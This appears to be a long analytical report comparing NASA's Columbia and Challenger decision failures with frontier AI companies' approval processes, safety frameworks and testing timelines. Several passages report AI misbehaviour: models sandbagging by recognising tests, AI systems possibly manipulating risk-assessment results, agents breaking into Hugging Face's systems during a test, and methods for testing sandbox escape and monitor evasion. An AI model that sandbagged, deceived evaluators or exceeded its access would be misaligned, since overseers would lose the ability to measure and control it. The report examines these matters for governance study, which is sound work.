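NASA had reorganized its reviews by the time Columbia flew, and the engineers studying the foam strike had a direct route to the Mission Management Team. Even so, most of the qualifications on their evidence were lost between a Boeing engineer's work and the team's minutes.

The engineer used Crater, an equation that dates from Apollo-era work on tiny meteoroids. In the form printed by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it is

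p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here *p* is how deep a piece of debris digs into a tile. *L*, *d* and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the piece. *V* is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and *V\** is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S_T* and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The 0.0195 is an empirical constant, so the equation is only as reliable as the tests behind it, which used small pieces against single tiles.

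| | Tested or approved range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

Someone checking the equation's inputs one by one would have found that shape, density and speed were within limits and that the diameter was three times too large. Volume shows the problem much better. The board estimated that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, and the engineers at the time thought it might have 640 times the volume.

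The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced California staff. When Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of a tile, the Debris Assessment Team noted that it had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. These were good reasons to expect less damage than Crater predicted, but neither had been tested with a suitcase-sized block of foam.

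The analysis of the wing's leading edge was even weaker. It relied on a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. According to the equation, anything that struck at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at that angle because foam is less dense than ice. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this, but they did no further analysis.

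On January 23, the team discussed adding a slide saying it wanted pictures of the wing, then decided against it. At seven the next morning, it briefed Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater had never been tested on anything close to this size. It concluded that, within these limits, its analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

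The board criticized the team's slides for playing down key assumptions and uncertainties. Its report includes an analysis of one Boeing slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale professor known for his work on presenting data. According to the slide's title, the test data indicated "conservatism". The word referred to the models for predicting damage, but a hurried reader could take it as reassurance about the damage itself. The comparison between 1,920 cubic inches of foam and 3 cubic inches in the tests came at the bottom, in the lowest level of bullet points. Tufte also complained that "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times on the slide with very different meanings.

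Tufte was right about the slide, but its layout can't explain the Mission Management Team's decision. McCormack had heard the main uncertainties aloud, and the managers he briefed an hour later did not see the slides. The word "conservatism" also matched what the engineers believed about Crater. If anyone with doubts had been looking at the slide, a clearer version would have made the engineers' assumption easier to challenge.

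The managers met at eight. Before they discussed the foam, Phil Engelauf of the flight director's office said he had told the crew there were "no concerns" about it. About 25 minutes later, McCormack gave his summary from memory. He said there could be significant tile damage, that one case was unfinished, and that there was a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. He also said the thermal analysis did not indicate a potential for burn-through. He did not say that the team had used Crater far outside the conditions it had been tested for.

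Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated his report more firmly in her questions. She asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage and only some tiles to replace, and he said it did. When he added that a large area of tile might be missing, she asked whether that would be a "turnaround issue only", and he agreed again. Calvin Schomburg, NASA's tile expert, said he saw no danger to the flight. People listening by telephone couldn't hear him, so Ham repeated his view for them in one sentence. Nobody asked a technical question or requested the analysis in writing.

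In summaries of the Columbia foam analysis for senior managers, "our limited analysis does not show a danger" became "there is no danger". An 8:59 entry in the Mission Evaluation Room log recorded the bottom line as no apparent safety issue. The official minutes, which Ham signed, did not mention the foam.

The crew had received the most confident version of the assessment, before the team presented its results. Late on January 23, flight director Steve Stich wrote to Rick Husband and William McCool that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

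Rocha noticed part of the problem on January 26, when he wrote to McCormack and others that they had left Ham with the impression that all the work was finished, although a serious case had still been open. He also reported that this case, damage near the landing-gear door, now looked safe. McCormack corrected the record with Ham the next day and confirmed the team's conclusion. By then most of the engineers agreed that the analysis showed no danger to the flight, so McCormack had reported their conclusion fairly. But his summary left out the reasons for doubting it and the fact that the engineers still wanted pictures.

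That omission contributed to NASA missing a last chance to get images. On January 29, William Readdy, the associate administrator for space flight, discussed an offer of images from the Defense Department. He accepted it, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that the strike was not a safety issue. Nobody took the images. The team had reached its conclusion without images, and managers were now using that conclusion as a reason not to hurry to get any.

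Favorable results also reached more people than unfavorable ones. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley center, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson, including Rocha, but sent his worst scenario only to his own managers and a few engineers.

### Structural secrecy

Diane Vaughan calls this kind of loss structural secrecy. People divide up the work, each group knows its own part best, and each must pass its conclusions up the hierarchy instead of the evidence. Decision-makers can be unaware of something important even when everyone has reported honestly and followed the rules.

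Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, objected to the cold launch, but his objection did not reach George Hardy in time. *Power to Explore* reports that Powers's boss, John McCarty, did not think it was his place to decide whether the concern was valid and said Powers could have spoken for himself. Powers said that "you don't override your chain of command." Both gave reasonable accounts of their own roles, but neither told Hardy in time. Likewise, no official at Marshall saw the alarmed memos that Thiokol's O-ring task force wrote to its own management in 1985.

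The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA was circulating too much information with too little indication of what mattered, so readers had trouble "separating the wheat from the chaff." More paperwork would not necessarily have helped, because the person who needs a document can have access to it and still not read it.

Structural secrecy explains how people can withhold information without lying, but it does not explain every omission. Reinartz considered whether to tell Level II and chose not to. Marshall's managers evidently also had Thiokol remove a warning about low temperatures from the conclusions of a briefing for headquarters. Dunar and Waring argue that Marshall's managers kept quiet because they were confident in the joint, not because they were conspiring to hide its problems. This is believable, since a manager who thinks a warning is mistaken will naturally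 see it as clutter, but an innocent motive did not make headquarters any better informed.

### Bad communication or bad judgment?

The presidential commission put much of the blame on communication. It criticized Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally, and concluded that Moore and Aldrich had decided to launch without knowing the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have passed on the temperature warning, but thought the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years". It thought managers at all levels had received information about the joint but had failed to grasp how serious the problem was. Dunar and Waring also reject what they call the "bad communication" thesis, because they think Marshall's managers honestly misjudged the joint.

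The briefing at headquarters on August 19, 1985, is the best test of these explanations. Headquarters propulsion specialists were already reviewing the joints every month, and in July one of them had visited Marshall and recommended briefing Level I. If the trouble was mainly that headquarters didn't know, a thorough briefing should have changed what NASA did.

The briefing was thorough on most points. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall and Thiokol rated the field joint their highest concern, explained that NASA no longer classified it as redundant, and warned that the secondary ring might not seal if the primary leaked. They reported erosion on 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They concluded that flights could safely continue during a redesign, and NASA continued them.

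Even the erosion figures could seem reassuring or alarming, depending on whether they were counted per ring or per flight. Five eroded rings out of 111 is less than 5 percent. Each flight had six field joints, so 111 rings represent between 18 and 19 flights, which works out to about one eroded ring for every four flights.

The commission found that the erosion history presented that day was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters had the evidence and still accepted the wrong conclusion. This weakens the commission's emphasis on communication and supports the House committee's view that poor judgment kept the shuttle flying in the autumn of 1985.

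The briefing left out the effect of cold on the joint's seals, the subject that mattered most the following January. Marshall's managers had Thiokol delete the sentence linking low temperatures to poorer sealing. Ten days before the briefing, Thiokol had sent Marshall the results of bench tests on whether the secondary ring stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring kept contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. But Thiokol also told Marshall that it had no reason to suspect the primary ring would ever fail, which made these results seem less urgent.

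The House committee also overstated how widely the information had spread. Aldrich, the Level II manager, testified that the summer's reviews had bypassed his office in both directions, and that headquarters and Marshall had handled the money for the joint's new hardware without him. He had missed the fullest account anyone gave of the joint when he received the call about the recovery ships on January 27.

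Bad judgment is therefore the better explanation for why the shuttle was still flying in January 1986, though it flew on such a cold morning more because of bad communication. The two also reinforced each other. Headquarters received Marshall's judgment along with the facts, and relied on it because Marshall knew the joint better. Similarly, with Columbia, even a perfect summary would have included the engineers' mistaken conclusion that the flight was safe. But Ham would also have learned that they had based that conclusion on a tool tested on pieces hundreds of times smaller, and she might then have asked for pictures.

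Four kinds of information dropped out on the way up:

- dissent, including the continued objections of Thiokol's engineers and the Columbia team's wish for pictures;
- the limits of the tests behind a reassuring result;
- trends, because each review dealt with the latest flight and nobody assembled the whole record;
- waivers, which would have shown senior managers that the shuttle was flying under a suspended ban.

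## Who approves frontier AI training and releases, and who has to prove what?

Executives who approve a frontier AI model also rely on reports from people who know it better than they do. Each company publishes a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model that has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's protections were inadequate. Those conditions leave open who judges whether the protections are adequate and what happens when nobody can tell.

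### From the test results to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

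Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what it can do. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts. For a model over a threshold, a second report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides or names someone else to decide.

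| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests and writes the report | Staff | Internal experts |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Internal reviewers, and usually outside experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The policy names nobody, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case |

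Thiokol could have stopped Challenger's launch by holding to its objection, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power, because the chief executive can overrule it or decide without it. He or his designee also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board committee is a stronger check, at least on paper, because it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025).

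Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar mix of powers at Marshall, where he could both impose a launch constraint and waive it. Anthropic has some protection against this because only the board can approve policy changes, and staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

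Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, corporate bodies "such as" the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council must review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong. The quoted rule doesn't specify which body has the final say. In 2025 the lab's framework also required a governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before the general release of a model with one of the critical capabilities listed in the framework.

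None of these procedures normally requires the consent of anyone outside the company. Anthropic sometimes has to commission an external review of a Risk Report, for instance if the Trust asks for one, but the reviewers can only comment.

### What the company has to show

The standard of proof depends on whether the company is training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
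|---|---|---|
| Training | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; at High, secure the model against theft | "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model |
| Internal use | At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed |
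| Public release | At High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | An explanation of whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" |

At OpenAI, the burden of proof depends on whether a model's scores reach a threshold the company set in advance. Below the threshold, someone has to produce evidence of danger. Without it, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Once a model crosses the threshold, the group has to be confident in the safeguards before it can recommend a release.

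NASA's rules for In-Flight Anomalies were similarly weak because managers could avoid them by not declaring an anomaly, as they did after STS-112. OpenAI reduces this danger by treating any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI also allows for sandbagging, in which a model, unlike an O-ring, can recognize a test and perform differently than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome that, they are supposed to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

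The requirement for safeguards is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the same forum, objected that the safeguards sections mostly specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI gives examples of evidence, such as how much effort expert testers need to get past a safeguard, but no figure for how much risk may remain. A figure would be hard to defend, as NASA's 1 in 100,000 showed, but without one, two honest reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether the safeguards pass.

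OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework adds a useful requirement that OpenAI document, for the models covered, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Thiokol's certificate for Challenger contained nothing like this. A condition such as "valid down to 53 degrees" would have forced discussion of the engineers' question. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

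Anthropic's highest standard is in its recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should make a strong argument that, for example, using or stealing its models will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet several of these standards but does not promise to. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, so it firmly commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has the clear lead described in the table, and this commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has that lead. The second is when all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

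The amount of evidence that triggers extra caution also varies within Anthropic's policy. For a misaligned model, it is enough that the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. For automated research, Anthropic must determine that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of progress. A company that waits for this proof about automated research may get it only after the change is well under way.

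### When the tests can't settle it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. These protections included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, required the company to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had been able to do this for earlier models but could not clearly do it for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. If they had not been ready, the policy would have allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to acceptable levels.

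OpenAI faced a similar question with GPT-6 Astra and had less time to consider it. On August 7, 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that the night before, it had concluded it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the model. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored the model for risky actions wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

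By September 1 OpenAI had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Waiting for proof before tightening security would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. This case shows that inconclusive results can be an early sign of a real danger, though one case can't show how often such precautions turn out to be necessary.

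In both cases the company responded to doubt by adding safeguards and kept going. Anthropic released Opus 4, and OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its new requirements. Shuttle managers rarely had that option on the eve of a launch, because nobody could add a heater to the booster joint overnight. Adding safeguards is often a sensible compromise for an AI company, but someone then has to prove that they work, because treating a model as dangerous does little good without that proof.

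That question was especially difficult for Astra because the Preparedness Framework had no detailed standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Its examples all concerned the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI was therefore working out what Critical safeguards should be when it already had a model that would need to meet them. It could at least tailor the safeguards to Astra's capabilities, but people who already know which requirements a model can meet are badly placed to decide how strict those requirements should be.

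Anthropic gave doubt less weight with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4, which it had treated as over a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy's update page that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case about the dangers of misalignment. Anthropic did not treat Opus 4.6 as over the threshold, but it did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The uncertainty therefore led to much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, but Anthropic had no formal obligation to show that the risk was acceptable.

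In an older case, Anthropic gave its models more benefit of the doubt. It disclosed in October 2024 that some of its capability tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that a large underestimate was unlikely and that the risk was minimal, and it began tracking such gaps. That judgment relied on the company's confidence in results from tests it knew were incomplete, though it may have been right about those models, which were much weaker than today's.

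"Cannot rule out" needs a limit too, because nobody can rule out every danger with certainty. For Astra, OpenAI cited strong test results and expert opinion, which are better reasons for caution than the mere possibility of harm. Neither company publishes the probability at which it considers a danger ruled out.

### A safety case before training continues

Most of these rules apply to models that already exist. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed also requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Its two published frameworks predate the proposal and don't contain that requirement. The new version of the Preparedness Framework would be an obvious place to adopt it.

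Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and describe them as arguments for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. The company would then have the burden of proof from the beginning, even if no test had found anything alarming.

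A safety case for training might start from the claim that continuing to the next checkpoint, a saved version of the model, poses no unacceptable risk. The company would have to break this into smaller claims and support each one. OpenAI's framework already lists suitable evidence for some of them:

- To show that the model can't break out of its test environment, engineers can first let it try to bypass weaker versions of the barriers. If it fails against those, they have some reason to trust the real ones.
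- To show that monitors would catch a harmful action, testers can train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how often the monitors detect it.
- To show that people could step in, the company can measure whether trained staff understand an alarm and act on it before significant harm occurs.

A safety case for training is difficult to make because the run changes the system the case describes. Evidence from the last checkpoint may not apply to the next one, just as Thiokol could learn little about a seal at 29 degrees from a test at 75. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how much margin to leave between a model and a dangerous threshold. A safety case for training would therefore need to include a limit on how far the run may go before someone has to renew the case.

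Shuttle engineers had to worry that poor tests or biased colleagues would distort the evidence about a booster. With an advanced AI model, the model itself could also distort the evidence. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and can deceive people. Those standards include careful analysis of whether the systems have manipulated the results.

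The company would still write the argument, and would also judge it unless it gave the decision to someone else. A persuasive document can be wrong, as the short written recommendation to launch Challenger was. Safety cases would help most if their reviewers could stop the run and treated the lack of a convincing argument as a reason to do so.

### What reversibility changes

How much proof to demand depends partly on whether the company can undo the decision. The calculation for Challenger compared the harm of a delay with the risk that the delay would remove. For AI it needs one more quantity, *r*, the share of the harm that the company could still prevent by reversing course. Let a delay cost 1 and a disaster cost *L*, and let *p* be the chance of a disaster that waiting would remove. Going ahead makes sense only if

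*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) < 1, so *p* < 1 ÷ (*L* × (1 − *r*))

Suppose again that a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. The values of *r* below are made up to show how much reversibility matters.

| Decision | Share of harm that reversing would prevent | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | 0 | 0.1 percent |
| A staged release that the company can withdraw | 70 percent | 0.33 percent |
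| A monitored training run that the company can pause | 90 percent | 1 percent |

If the best estimate of the risk were 0.2 percent, the company should not publish the weights, because the expected harm would be twice that of a delay. It could go ahead with the staged release, where the expected harm would be 0.6 times that of a delay, or continue the training run, where it would be 0.2 times. The same evidence about the model can therefore justify one decision but not another.

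Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company has published them, it can't recall the copies people keep or monitor what they do with the model, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals. Publishing therefore makes harm both more likely and harder to stop. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. Under it, releasing weights can require a new review, even for a model already in use, and the tests for the release should include retraining. Waiting has a further advantage, because a company that holds back the weights can still publish them later.

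A staged release lets the company learn from limited use before it widens access. OpenAI used a form of this with Astra. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would restrict the strongest cyber features, and that the safeguards on the general version might sometimes block legitimate work. Accepting some false alarms is reasonable if an interrupted task does far less harm than an attack. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it, so *r* depends on how quickly the company notices misuse.

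A company can pause a training run, as OpenAI did in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. According to OpenAI, the run resumed on August 28. A company that pauses this way loses computing time and perhaps a lead over competitors, but it keeps the model and can continue from where it stopped.

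Pausing works only if someone notices the problem before the harm is done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for tightening the company's controls, the evidence about Astra and an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. No later pause could undo the break-in. If monitoring and pausing prevented only half the harm from a training run instead of 90 percent, the highest acceptable risk in the table would fall from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. A pause also can't recover stolen weights, so OpenAI's requirement to secure High models during development matters even if the company never releases them.

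A company that can reverse a decision therefore needs less proof that the model is safe, but more proof that it can intervene in time. To justify accepting ten times the chance of failure, it has to show that it could prevent 90 percent of the harm. Most AI decisions are easier to stage or reverse than a shuttle launch was. Nobody could shut off the solid boosters once they had ignited, and Challenger's managers could not test the joint on a partial launch first. Publishing a model's weights is the AI decision most like a launch, so NASA's normal rule that those who wanted to fly had to prove it was safe suits it well.

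AI companies also face competition that NASA did not: nobody else would have launched a shuttle in the cold if NASA had waited, but a rival may release a similar model if an AI company waits. If four-fifths of the danger would exist anyway, a delay removes only one-fifth of it, so the highest risk the company can accept becomes five times as large. This reasoning is valid for a single company, but if several use it at once, each can treat the danger from the others' models as fixed and release a model that none of them would consider safe if judged on its own.

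Both companies restrict this argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report in which comparison with competitors is a major reason for the decision to proceed.

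## Do schedule pressure and tolerated anomalies appear in AI approvals?

A company's rules are a poor guide to how it will behave when a launch date is close. NASA had strict rules and still launched Challenger. The record of AI companies under pressure between 2024 and 2026 is mixed. Reporters have documented executives setting aside warnings and tests being rushed, but the companies have also stopped training runs and held back new models, to their own disadvantage.

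### The argument that AI companies are drifting

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistakes. They compare Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They argue that people in each case gradually came to accept warning signs as normal, and that four mechanisms made this easier. They think all four now operate at once in AI companies.

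Others had made the comparison more briefly. *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, likened the race to train AI models to the pressure to launch Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quoted the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's term to companies that let AI systems act on untrusted text. Attackers can hide instructions in such text, but usually nothing goes wrong. Rehberger thought companies were dropping human checks because "it worked last time".

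Barkett and colleagues put production pressure first. They argue that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes any test that might delay a release look like an obstacle. They say this pressure has already moved the burden of proof onto people who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. They support that claim with four works on AI races and cooperation, three of them from 2018 or earlier, so it rests more on theory than on evidence from recent approvals. The claim is also too broad, because OpenAI's rules put the burden of proof on the company once a model crosses a threshold.

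The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests were sound, and they hold the next model to a looser standard. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a sign that the danger is real, as Barkett and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that earlier uneventful releases had made anyone complacent.

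The main evidence offered for structural secrecy is the public departure of safety researchers who said their companies put products first. These departures may be better evidence for Charles Perrow's explanation of the shuttle decisions, in which people with power hear an objection and overrule it. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had led its work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. His complaint fits Perrow's explanation because someone in that position can usually make himself heard.

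The evidence is strongest for the last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. But "erosion" is the wrong word for AI, because AI companies started out without a comparable regulator, whereas the FAA had handed over work it once did itself.

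They concede that all this evidence is also consistent with "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions." A company that rewrites its safety policy every year might be lowering its standards or correcting mistakes in a new field. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and say they cannot easily prove that this awareness doesn't help.

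### How long testers get

The best-documented case of hurried testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. This was the first major use of the company's Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

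A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the process had been intense and afterward "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. In April, the team and company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. That was a sensible precaution, because executives can accept bad news more easily when they can still launch a model. But the team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

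A year later the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one tester's objection: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, and OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones.

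Automation can save a lot of time on tests with thousands of questions, but it saves less when experts have to design a new experiment or work out why a model behaved strangely. The outside groups that test models before release often do this expert work, and they have had only short access to the models. The figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, compiled the list from public documents and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

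| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

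The table shows no steady decline in access time, and METR's access to o3 was longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report, so different testers may have had very different experiences. But every period is shorter than the 20 business days that count as appropriate for most such evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The UK institute had 15 percent of that time for Opus 4.6. The table includes only cases in which somebody published a figure, and companies do most of their testing themselves.

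A short testing period limited the evidence available for the approval of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received a first version on January 24, twelve days before the launch. It decided against a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model on schedule. The missing assessment would have been a reason to delay the launch if Anthropic had needed Apollo's findings to justify the release.

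Some models may have had even less scrutiny. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, notes that OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 but none for the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro released the same day. According to the post, no safety tests on Pro were known, though OpenAI may have tested it without publishing the results or decided that the tests of the other version covered it. The post was later corrected after readers pointed out that Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, and that people had noticed the gap before. An omission that recurs with each new model and causes no visible harm is close to what NASA's reviewers saw with foam.

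The complaint about pace continued through 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's job let him see the process unusually well, though people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees.

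### What made the companies change their rules?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test of whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, its policy changes should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves, the policy language should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to rivals should become more entrenched. Barkett and colleagues leave the test to future researchers, but five recent changes allow a rough first attempt.

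| Change | Direction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI adds a clause on less careful rivals | Looser | Competition |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Looser | Competition |
| August 2026: OpenAI begins rewriting its framework | Stricter, by its own account | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities |
| September 2026: OpenAI proposes safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues | Stricter | Experience with its own models |
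| November 2026: Anthropic raises its standards for starting the next training run | Stricter | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI presented its clause as a response to risks that a rival's release had already changed, and Anthropic did not want to stop while less careful developers continued. Both companies gave competition as the reason for a looser rule, as Barkett and colleagues' test predicts under normalization.

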